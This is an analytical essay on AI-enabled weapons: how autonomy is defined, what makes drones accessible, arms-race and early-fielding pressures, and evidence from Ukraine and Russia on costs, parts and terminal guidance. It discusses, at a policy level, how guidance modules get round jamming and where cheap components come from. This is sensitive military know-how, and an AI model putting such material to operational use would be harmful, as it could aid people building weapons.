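# Accessible AI weapons, military competition and the pressure to field them early

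## What are AI weapons, and what would it mean for them to be accessible?

An AI weapon is a weapon, or a system that chooses targets for weapons, whose main function depends on machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The term covers both a small drone that steers itself into a truck and headquarters software that ranks buildings for attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses public material from 2019 to 2024 to list such systems in nine countries, including Estonia, Iran and Turkey as well as the United States, Russia and China. Some of the systems are still in development, while others have been used in combat.

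Some writers argue that AI weapons differ from earlier military technologies. They say that building a nuclear bomb or a stealth aircraft takes rare materials or a large defence industry, while the parts and software of an AI weapon are cheap, commercial and easy to copy. More rivals can therefore enter the competition, and all of them have reason to hurry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues hold a version of this view, pointing out that the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small. They worry that wide access will make dangerous escalation easier, for instance when a military sends out drone swarms without adequate testing.

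Testing the argument requires clear definitions of "AI weapon" and "accessible". People use "AI weapon" for machines that leave the operator very different amounts to do, and "accessible" for anything from owning one drone to winning battles with thousands.

### How much a person still decides

A strike involves at least four decisions: whether to send a weapon, what to hit, whether to go ahead, and whether to call off the attack at the last moment. Counting how many of these decisions a person makes is a crude but fairly good way to tell the main kinds of system apart.

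Decision-support systems, such as the US military's Project Maven, are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve. A person using one formally keeps all four decisions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that ran as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may be accurate, but it omits that the person chooses from a list that software compiled. When targets are processed quickly, a person can also formally make all four decisions without considering each one carefully. According to a Washington Post report, which Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relayed, US forces used an AI system from the company Anthropic against nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many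 analysts can work in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a given target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. One example is a first-person view (FPV) drone with terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last part of its flight. A pilot flies this small drone through its own camera, often as a one-way weapon. If enemy jamming cuts the radio link near the target, the software can steer the drone to the vehicle the pilot has already marked. The pilot has decided whether to launch, what to hit and when to commit, but cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. "Fire and forget" guided missiles are also semi-autonomous. Congressional Research Service (2024) describes them as using autonomous functions against targets that a human has identified.

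An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Conversation, an outlet in which academics write for the public, gave the example of "drone hunters" in Ukraine, which track and disable incoming drones by themselves. A person decides to switch the system on in a certain place, and the system picks out the drones. If someone watches the system and can stop it, a person also decides whether to do so.

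Much of the literature classifies the same weapons by the human's role in the "loop". A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot act without one, on the loop if the human supervises and can intervene, and out of the loop if the weapon operates alone. Sources disagree about which of these categories count as autonomous. *Warfare* (2026) treats on-the-loop systems as semi-autonomous, whereas the US military counts a weapon that an operator only supervises as autonomous if it can choose its own targets. Counts of a country's autonomous weapons could therefore differ depending on the definition used.

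### The American definition, and a drone that is hard to place

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that the most often cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The first version, issued in 2012, said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed but that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. The Pentagon is now rewriting the directive on President Trump's orders and had not published a new edition by late September 2026, according to a Washington Post report relayed in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*.

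The policy does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for a weapon that finds its own targets. A former official whose office rewrote the policy said in the defence publication War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought the old version was a ban.

The definition doesn't mention machine learning. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it covers decades-old weapons such as missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines (which the Pentagon's policy excludes in a separate clause). The Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking weapon from the late 1980s, is autonomous by this definition but uses only simple tracking functions. So an autonomous weapon need not use AI, and many AI weapons are not autonomous. According to Sari (2026), older systems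 mostly operated where there were no civilians, but machine learning software that recognises objects in changing scenes is likely to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

Governments also choose definitions that suit them. Lundgren and Wood recount that the British defence ministry once used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. That would have been much harder to say under the American definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons.

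Even with a fixed definition, an outsider often cannot tell whether a weapon meets it. The Russian Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then strikes and destroys itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as a drone that identifies and crashes into targets independently, but they qualify its AI-based targeting with "reportedly". Footage of a Lancet circling over a road and diving onto a howitzer would look the same in three different cases. A pilot may have steered it all the way down by video. A pilot may have marked the howitzer and left the last seconds to terminal guidance, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. Or the software may have found the howitzer without anyone choosing it. A camera and processor in the wreckage would fit the last two cases equally well.

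The American categories depend partly on orders and procedures, so even full knowledge of the machine would not always be enough to classify it. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target that an operator has selected, but does not count a model of tank as one. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when its crew sends it against a particular column, and autonomous when the crew sends it to find any tank of that model in the valley. For some homing munitions, the classification depends on the crew's firing procedures, which are meant to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, draws the same line. It does not consider a loitering munition autonomous if a person has designated the target, however long the munition waits for the right moment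 to strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission.

Public claims and denials that an army has used an autonomous weapon therefore depend on trusting what the manufacturer, the army or an opponent says about settings and orders.

### Four questions about access

A weapon is more accessible the less money, material, skill and organisation an actor needs to obtain it and use it effectively. The actor may be a great power, a small state, a militia or a criminal group. Obtaining a weapon is very different from using it effectively, and four questions help to break down the difference.

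Whether an actor can buy or make an AI weapon depends on prices, export controls, parts and software. The civilian origin of much AI helps newcomers most with this acquisition step.

Accessibility depends partly on whether the actor can operate the weapon. Somebody has to fly or launch it, maintain it, plan its missions and recognise when its software has gone wrong. The Department of Defense asks for training and doctrine that teach operators the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. Downloading a model does not provide that training or doctrine.

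Accessibility also depends on whether the actor can make the weapon work against a defended enemy. The Pentagon's list of causes of failure includes jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and situations that nobody anticipated. Machine learning can help against jamming, which disrupts remotely piloted drones, and the former official in War on the Rocks gives this as a reason why AI-enabled weapons have proved necessary in Ukraine. But trained models are brittle, meaning that their performance can drop sharply outside the conditions they were trained in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Someone who copies such a model also copies this weakness, and may lack the data to fix it.

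Whether the actor can do all this in large numbers depends on its factories, supply lines, crews and money. Scholars of military innovation use the term adoption capacity for the money and organisational change a military needs to use an innovation effectively. Even a cheap drone can require a lot of both if using ten thousand of them means retraining brigades and moving funds away from tanks.

The four questions can have different answers for the same weapon. A militia with a dozen armed drones might be able to kill an official or close an airport, but not stop an armoured brigade. The first two questions matter most for terrorism. Competition between states depends mainly on the third and fourth, because a rival that owns AI weapons but cannot make them work against a defended opponent has not narrowed the military gap by much. Evidence about the price of a drone helps answer only the first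 question, though it is easy to mistake a low price for an answer to the others.

### Races, dilemmas and early fielding

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons faster than normal in response to each other. Rising budgets alone are not enough to show this, because two states may both spend more when a technology matures or when each fears a third country. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that uncertainty about what AI weapons can do has prompted several nations to invest heavily, and that these investments "risk becoming reciprocal responses among rivals". They describe this as a risk and do not claim that it has already happened.

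A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and lead them to respond. This can happen even if no state wants war. For example, one state buys interceptor drones to protect its airfields. Its neighbour's missiles are now a weaker deterrent, so the neighbour buys more, which the first state interprets as preparation for an attack. A security dilemma can set off an arms race, but states may also race because one of them does intend to attack.

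Fielding a weapon means giving it to forces for operational use, as distinct from developing or testing it. The Department of Defense uses the term regardless of how the weapon reached those forces, so a prototype that a unit takes into combat counts as fielded even if it is still officially experimental.

Premature fielding is fielding a weapon before there is evidence that it works reliably enough for its intended use. How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The Pentagon's standard reflects this by calling for testing under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, to a level that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement. An interceptor that hits other drones over open sea can reasonably go into service with less evidence than a weapon that selects human targets in a town.

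How quickly a military fields a weapon is a separate matter from whether the weapon is ready. A weapon fielded within weeks may be ready if it is a modest change to a well-tested design or if the testers worked fast. A military may also spend ten years on a weapon and still field it prematurely, without ever testing it against jamming. Under the same policy, senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, in cases of urgent military need, to waive the high-level review that new autonomous weapons otherwise go through before development and again before fielding. The waiver clause does not cover the policy's separate section on testing. A waiver therefore removes a check on the test evidence, which is a reason for concern, but the evidence itself may still exist.

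A weapon's results are also an unreliable guide to whether it was fielded too early, because a thoroughly tested weapon can fail and an untested one can succeed by luck. The judgment has to depend on what the military knew when it fielded the weapon. This is harder in wartime, since combat may be the only way to learn how a weapon performs against a real opponent. A military that fields a few weapons early, watches them closely and withdraws the ones that fail is doing something close to testing, but it can't claim this if it fields thousands and keeps no records.

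### The chain of claims

The argument that easy access makes it dangerous to compete over AI weapons consists of four claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Easy access brings more rivals and shorter leads. This needs access in the demanding sense, with weapons that work against a defended enemy and in quantity. If only rich and well-organised militaries manage that, cheap parts may widen ownership and leave the ranking of powers much as it was.
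2. More rivals and shorter leads raise the pressure to field weapons early. It is possible that they do the opposite. A state that expects others to copy its weapon within months gains less from being first, and may prefer to wait and copy.
3. Pressure leads states to field weapons before they are ready. Pressure could also produce faster testing or larger budgets, and commanders have their own reasons to refuse a weapon that might hit their troops.
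4. Early fielding does harm, through civilian deaths, losses to a force's own side or escalation that nobody intended. Against this stands the harm of waiting, when a working weapon would have saved lives. Harm alone would not confirm the rest of the chain, either: a state fighting for survival might rush a weapon into use however few rivals could build one.

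## Are AI weapons easier to obtain than earlier weapons?

The usual argument that AI weapons are easier to obtain than earlier weapons comes from AI researchers. In July 2015 a group of them released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference, and more than 34,000 people have signed it. The letter covers autonomous weapons, such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones whose pilots make every targeting decision. It argues that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", so all significant military powers could mass-produce them cheaply. They would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and sooner or later reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The letter calls for a ban on offensive autonomous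 weapons.

In this argument, states make the weapons, and armed groups get them once they leak from state arsenals. The Kalashnikov spread in roughly this way. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, a reply to the letter, Simpson points out that the Soviet Union armed its favoured insurgents with the rifle, and that after the Soviet collapse the guns turned up in failed states and dictatorships. He thinks geopolitics largely explains why small wars are fought with Kalashnikovs rather than American M16s. If he is right, a weapon can spread because it needs no rare materials, but how far it spreads depends a good deal on which governments choose to supply it.

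Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later made a version of the argument in which armed groups build their own weapons. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he describes how a group could turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons with open-source software. Commercial drones can already fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a particular person. Russell argues that once somebody adapts such software for killing, there is no practical way to stop the code from spreading, and governments can only try to control the machines that run it.

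Russell worries about autonomous weapons used in large numbers. A small group can fly only as many piloted drones as it has pilots, but it could launch a great many autonomous ones, and he thinks swarms could kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions. He thinks a handful of home-made autonomous weapons would not be very different from a handful of piloted ones, though assassination would become easier without a radio link to jam or trace.

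This part of the argument is more speculative. The home-made weapons Russell cites from real attacks, such as the 13 drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria, either had pilots or flew to a fixed location. He proposes that intelligence services look for people who stockpile components or build assembly lines, which suggests he expects a swarm to be much harder to hide than a single drone.

### Comparison with other weapons

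The signatories compared autonomous weapons with nuclear bombs and rifles. The table below adds guided missiles and cyber tools because they are hard to obtain for other reasons. The drone prices come from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Weapon | Scarce input | Unit cost | Skill needed | Ease of copying | Ease of detection |
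|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very high, mostly for the programme behind the first bomb | A great deal to build one, much less to use one | Low | High, because the plants are large and inspectors know what to look for |
| Precision-guided missiles | Seekers, engines and specialised factories | High; some cost millions of dollars | Trained crews and good intelligence about targets | Low to moderate | Moderate; tests and launchers are often visible |
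| Assault rifles | None | Low | Little | High | Low |
| Cyber tools | Unknown flaws in software, and people who can find them | Almost nothing per copy, sometimes a lot to develop | High against a well-defended network | High once the code leaks, until the defender fixes the flaw | Low before use |
| AI-guided drones | Battlefield data and trained units | Under $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine; about $300 for one added guidance module | Weeks to months for a pilot, longer for a whole force | High for airframes and basic software, lower for software suited to a particular battlefield | Low for a few, higher for mass production |

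The signatories were right about raw materials. Anyone who wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments track closely, while a small drone needs no part that is as tightly controlled. But drones are harder to use effectively. Even a rudimentary nuclear weapon gives its owner enormous power and takes comparatively little skill to use. A drone usually destroys one vehicle or kills a few people, so an army needs a lot of them and has to use them well.

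The comparison with the rifle has a different weakness, which is that a drone can become useless when the enemy changes its jamming, and someone then has to modify it. A Kalashnikov made in 1960 may still fire today. AI-guided drones resemble cyber tools in that they are easy to copy, but a copy may not work for long.

States can copy airframes quickly. SpektreWorks, an American firm with perhaps fifteen employees, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed attack drone. Steckler reports that the firm won a $30 million contract in 2025 and had its version flying in combat less than a year later. Trained software is even easier to copy because it is only a file.

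### Parts, software, data and people

The airframe is the most commercial part of an AI-guided drone, and it is cheap largely because China makes so many. Chinese drones make up over 80 percent of the world market and 90 percent of the American commercial market, according to Steckler. American manufacturers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on course to control the market for the older, simpler chips that handle flight control and communications.

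One manufacturer said that US government limits on Chinese components in weapons make building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". Wages add to the difference. A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Many drones on the Pentagon's own approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Ukraine has tried for years to stop using Chinese parts but hasn't fully succeeded.

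Cheap airframes therefore depend heavily on exports from China, which could restrict the parts in a crisis. That is a serious risk for a state that wants hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but it hardly matters to a militia that wants a dozen and can buy them in shops.

Cameras and small processors are also sold commercially. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, observe that most robots need only modest chips, largely the same ones used in ordinary civilian products. Their example, a small Nvidia module, performs far below the threshold for American export controls. Russian and Ukrainian drones have both carried processors from the same Nvidia line, which Russia buys through grey-market suppliers.

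No processor yet available at any price can fit on a small, cheap drone and also run the best models. Steckler reports that the top object-detection models for small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene take far longer to reach a decision than combat allows. A rich military can overcome some of these limits by putting a better computer on a bigger aircraft, but that aircraft would no longer be cheap.

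The basic vision software is open source. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider fitting it to a weapon non-trivial, but say the engineers who can do it are neither scarce nor restricted. Such models are small and recognise fixed categories of military equipment reasonably well. They are much worse at telling a working tank from a wrecked one, or a soldier from a civilian. Steckler notes that American weapons have used automatic target recognition and terminal guidance for decades. The main change is that a Ukrainian start-up, The Fourth Law, now sells a guidance module for $300, so armies can add such guidance to ordinary drones.

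Battlefield data is much harder to get. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality and scope of military datasets to limit the spread of autonomous weapons more than anything else. The self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and still employs people to help the cars through difficult situations. Steckler points out that no military has a comparable dataset for unfamiliar battlefields, where the enemy also uses decoys and smoke to mislead the software.

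Money does not quickly fix a lack of usable data. The manager of a US Army project that supplies AI to other Army programmes said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. An army that is already fighting is more likely to collect useful footage than one that is merely rich. That advantage may not last, because others can steal its datasets or trained models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore rather protect datasets and models than restrict AI research in general.

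Trained units are also scarce, and nobody can steal or download them. Ukrainian soldiers told reporters that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. One analyst estimates that at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. The US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps has courses lasting two to fifteen days. Steckler leaves open whether these schools can produce enough pilots with the skills a modern battlefield requires.

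### Large models

The models that steer drones have little in common with frontier models, the largest and most capable general AI systems, which run in data centres. Militaries use frontier models mainly for decision support. An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of daily targets the military could process from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Steckler reports that the figure rose to 5,000 after the military added Anthropic's Claude to its Maven software. These figures don't measure whether strikes hit the right targets, and Steckler notes that the faster pace of strikes in Iran has not brought strategic success.

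Only a few companies can build such models, but others publish models that come close. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without the developer's permission or supervision. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight and closed models on an index of many tests from the research group Epoch AI. Since January 2026, the open models have been four months behind on average. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not closed.

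The gap may be wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on public tests with scores on tests whose questions are private. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Even if the real lag is closer to eight months, it is short by military standards. Washington agreed in May 2023 to send American F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and they took fifteen months to arrive.

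A state with no AI industry can therefore get a fairly recent large model for free. It still has to pay for computers to run the model and connect the model to its own intelligence and command systems. There is much less evidence that militaries have done this with open models than that they could. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* (2025) reports that Chinese military analysts claimed that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, could already perform many military functions. This is a second-hand claim about what the models can do, and it does not establish that Chinese forces rely on them.

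DeepSeek is not very good evidence of easy access, because it is a product of China's own industry. The $6 million that the company gave as the cost of its R1 model covered only training, not chips, data centres or salaries. According to Project Ploughshares, DeepSeek also had access to Nvidia chips bought before American export restrictions took effect. A small state that downloads the finished model avoids most of these costs, but it depends on foreign companies to keep publishing new models.

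### The case that weapons spread more slowly than their parts

The main objection to the letter comes from an earlier work, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010). Its adoption-capacity theory holds that the more money or organisational change an innovation demands, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states try to adopt it.

The money needed depends mostly on the cost of each unit, and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. This part of the theory supports the signatories, since drones and AI software are cheap and have civilian uses. The organisational side is harder to measure. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz looks at how broadly a military defines its purpose, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a shock such as a lost war or a change of regime. He expects old organisations with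 narrow aims to find change hardest.

Horowitz's cases include aircraft carriers, which need a lot of money and organisation, and nuclear weapons, which need a lot of money but little reorganisation. Suicide bombing is the most useful case for judging cheap drones. It costs very little, yet while Al-Qaeda adopted it, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Horowitz attributes this to organisation, because established groups that had succeeded with other methods found it hard to change.

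So under this theory a cheap weapon can still spread unevenly. But Horowitz also finds that the wealthiest states often struggle with innovations that disrupt their doctrine and organisation, and that smaller, more nimble actors can gain on them. His theory therefore does not imply that AI weapons will leave the ranking of powers unchanged.

The theory has several problems. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies says the book never properly defines organisational capacity, which makes it tempting to argue in a circle and infer that a state had the capacity because it adopted the weapon. Critics in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, say that size would be a better measure of rigidity than age for terrorist groups. Motive also matters, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. The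 theory also treats adoption as a yes-or-no matter, which ignores differences in degree, such as the difference the reviewer points to between the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army, which both have rifles.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, applied similar reasoning to drones and reached a much more confident conclusion. They argued that designing and making advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other industries, and that using the weapons takes further organisation and infrastructure. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, reconnaissance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, so they judged fears about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated".

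According to an extract in The Diplomat's *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), one large American drone, such as a Reaper or a Global Hawk, needs between 300 and 600 skilled people on the ground. It adds that Israel had used drones since the 1970s but learned to exploit them fully only after its poor showing against Hezbollah in 2006. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Global Hawk flew 3 percent of surveillance missions and helped to track and destroy 40 percent of Iraq's tanks, but it depended on satellites to carry its pictures, command centres to process them and jet fighters to attack the tanks. A companion piece, The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), adds that rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat most drones of the time.

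The two authors wrongly predicted that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate". Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them FPV drones. The evidence about the Reaper and the Global Hawk was sound, but the authors assumed that all drone warfare had the same requirements as the American kind. Those aircraft fly long distances and send back huge amounts of data, while an FPV pilot sits fairly close to the front and needs no satellite.

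### What slows the richest military down

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, offers a newer test of the organisational argument, using autonomous drones as his case. He identifies eight barriers to their adoption by the American military and asks which would fall in a total war with a peer such as China.

| Barrier | What gets in the way | In a war with a peer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the sensors, computers and batteries that reliable autonomy needs | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
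| Cultural inertia | Officers prefer familiar aircraft and tactics, and keep failing programmes going | Would cause trouble early on and then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Purchasing rules and divided responsibilities delay contracts | Would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress protects old weapons and local jobs, and parts of the public oppose military AI | Would be among the first to fall |
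| Industrial challenges | The country lacks factories, cheap labour and replacements for Chinese parts | Output would rise, but labour would stay expensive and some parts would stay unavailable |
| Testing and evaluation | Officials need evidence that a weapon works in realistic combat | Would speed up, with some minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Units need doctrine, training, spare parts, radio frequencies and airspace | Would stay difficult however urgent the need |
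| Oversight | People have to approve the use of force | Some steps would speed up, but commanders would keep their authority |

The Replicator programme faced several of these barriers at once. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblade loitering munitions, which cost roughly $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. The money came from the existing services' budgets, and the services insisted on their usual contracts and chose the aircraft by committee.

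Soldiers do not always use the drones their military buys. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. A warship captain also put off an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

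Steckler predicts from historical examples that war with a peer would lower most of the barriers but not all. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but the Army and Marine Corps fought in Iraq and Afghanistan for years before they began serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. The barriers he expects to remain, such as missing components and untrained units, are the ones a government has to deal with before a war starts.

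All this fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory well. Congress appropriated roughly $1 trillion for defence in 2026, so lack of money can't explain the American difficulties. But Steckler builds openly on the theory, studies one country and draws many examples from his own service, so his paper illustrates the theory more than it independently confirms it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by Georgetown University's CSET, provides some further support. It found that Chinese defence experts complained of similar obstacles and that many thought their own military was behind the American one.

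Several of the eight barriers are typical of large, old militaries. A militia, for example, has no legislature protecting shipyard jobs and no generation of officers who made their careers in helicopters. The paper is therefore good evidence that the United States finds adoption hard, but weaker evidence that everyone else does.

### Do cheap weapons need less organisation?

Defenders of the access argument can reply that much of this organisation exists because the weapons are expensive. An aircraft that costs tens of millions of dollars justifies committees, specialists and years of tests, whereas a unit can try a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and throw it away. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Ukraine's leaders at first resisted FPV drones because they looked too low-tech, but gave in when front-line units demanded them.

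The reply is right about a single drone but much weaker for a force that uses thousands. Such a force doesn't need 300 specialists for each aircraft, as the Reaper does, but it does need a very large system for training, supply and repair. Ukraine has more than thirty drone training centres, trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting more. Its units accidentally jam one another's drones because so many share the same frequencies, and engineers spend hours fitting new software to different airframes. Russell expected autonomy to remove the need for pilots, but Steckler reports that all unmanned systems still need at least one.

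Cheap drones are also expensive in large numbers. Steckler reports that Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day. If each cost $1,000 and none came back, a year's supply would cost about $3.3 billion. That is far more than any militia could afford and a serious expense for a small state, but about a third of one percent of the American defence budget.

The signatories and Russell were clearly right that an actor can buy or make an AI weapon. The parts and basic software are commercial, and even large models can be downloaded within months. The reservation about Chinese parts applies mostly to states that want to buy in bulk.

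They are also mostly right about an actor's ability to operate one. An armed group can manage three months of training, and a drone bought with a guidance module is somewhat easier to operate. Gilli and Gilli are still right about large, long-range drones, which few countries could run the way the United States does.

The sceptics have the better case when the enemy is defended, because using AI weapons effectively then takes battlefield data, skilled crews and constant changes to keep up with jamming and decoys. But they misjudged who would succeed, as recent experience of war seems to have mattered more than wealth. Some American drones with multimillion-dollar backing performed badly when they first reached Ukraine, while cheap Ukrainian ones improved quickly.

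The sceptics' case is strongest on producing the weapons in large numbers. The signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply, but the most significant one has not yet managed to. The countries that have so far are at war, have cheap labour and buy Chinese parts. AI weapons have therefore become much easier to own, but still only a few states can fight a major war with them, and those states are not simply the richest.

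## Who uses cheap AI-guided weapons, and what do they gain?

Russia and Ukraine have both fitted some of their drones with AI guidance. Their war provides the best evidence so far of what this guidance adds to a cheap weapon, but much of it comes from people with a stake in the results, such as manufacturers selling guidance modules and officials trying to impress allies.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has written a detailed study of each side. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) uses Russian official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels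 and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

### Why jamming created demand for guidance

Jamming drowns out an FPV drone's radio link with noise. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 metres. A pilot therefore tends to lose control of the drone in the last seconds of an attack, when it needs the most careful steering. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works, a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

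Terminal guidance controls the drone during the last stretch of its flight. Once the pilot has marked a target, software on the drone tracks it from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. In some systems, the pilot can make small corrections if the link to the drone is still working.

The simplest versions follow a target without recognising what it is. Bondar describes the software on Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, as tracking contrast and movement without classifying objects, so it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor once the pilot has marked a target. The guidance is also not very precise: Ukrainian operators expect a hit within what they call a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably reach a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it.

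Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Jammers have no effect on the cable, but its weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can stay in the air. Terminal guidance avoids the extra weight, but the pilot loses control over the last part of the flight.

### How common is guidance, and how well does it work?

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS. It built or ordered nearly 2 million drones that year, so about one in 200 had AI guidance. The share has probably grown since. NORDA Dynamics, one of several Ukrainian companies that make guidance modules, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 of them by early 2026.

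Total production has also grown. Ukrainian officials estimate that the country made about 4.5 million drones in 2025, according to Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026), so NORDA's modules would fit about 1 percent of that year's output. Ukraine plans to make 7 million drones in 2026, and more than 65 percent of them, or just over 4.5 million, will be FPV drones, according to a Times article cited in Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, puts the figure at 8 to 9 million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). All these figures come from the Ukrainian side and do not separate AI-guided drones from ordinary ones.

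The best-known claim about performance is that guidance raises the hit rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. CSIS took these figures from interviews with several people from different military organisations and companies. Their agreement lends the figures some support, but nobody had measured the rates in a controlled comparison, and some of the companies sell guidance. Crews may also save their few guided drones for the clearest targets, which would make guidance look more effective than it is.

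The improvement also depends heavily on the pilot. The same study reports that small FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but 30 to 50 percent with highly skilled pilots. If guidance raises every pilot's rate to 75 percent, a typical pilot hits at least five times as often and a highly skilled one about twice as often. So guidance mostly helps armies that are short of good pilots, which includes nearly every army that has to train them quickly.

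CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Steckler found that an FPV pilot needs three months to become minimally effective, but the two figures describe different skills. Although guidance removes the hardest part of the flying, someone who has learned to mark a target still has to get the drone to the right area, find something worth hitting and recognise it.

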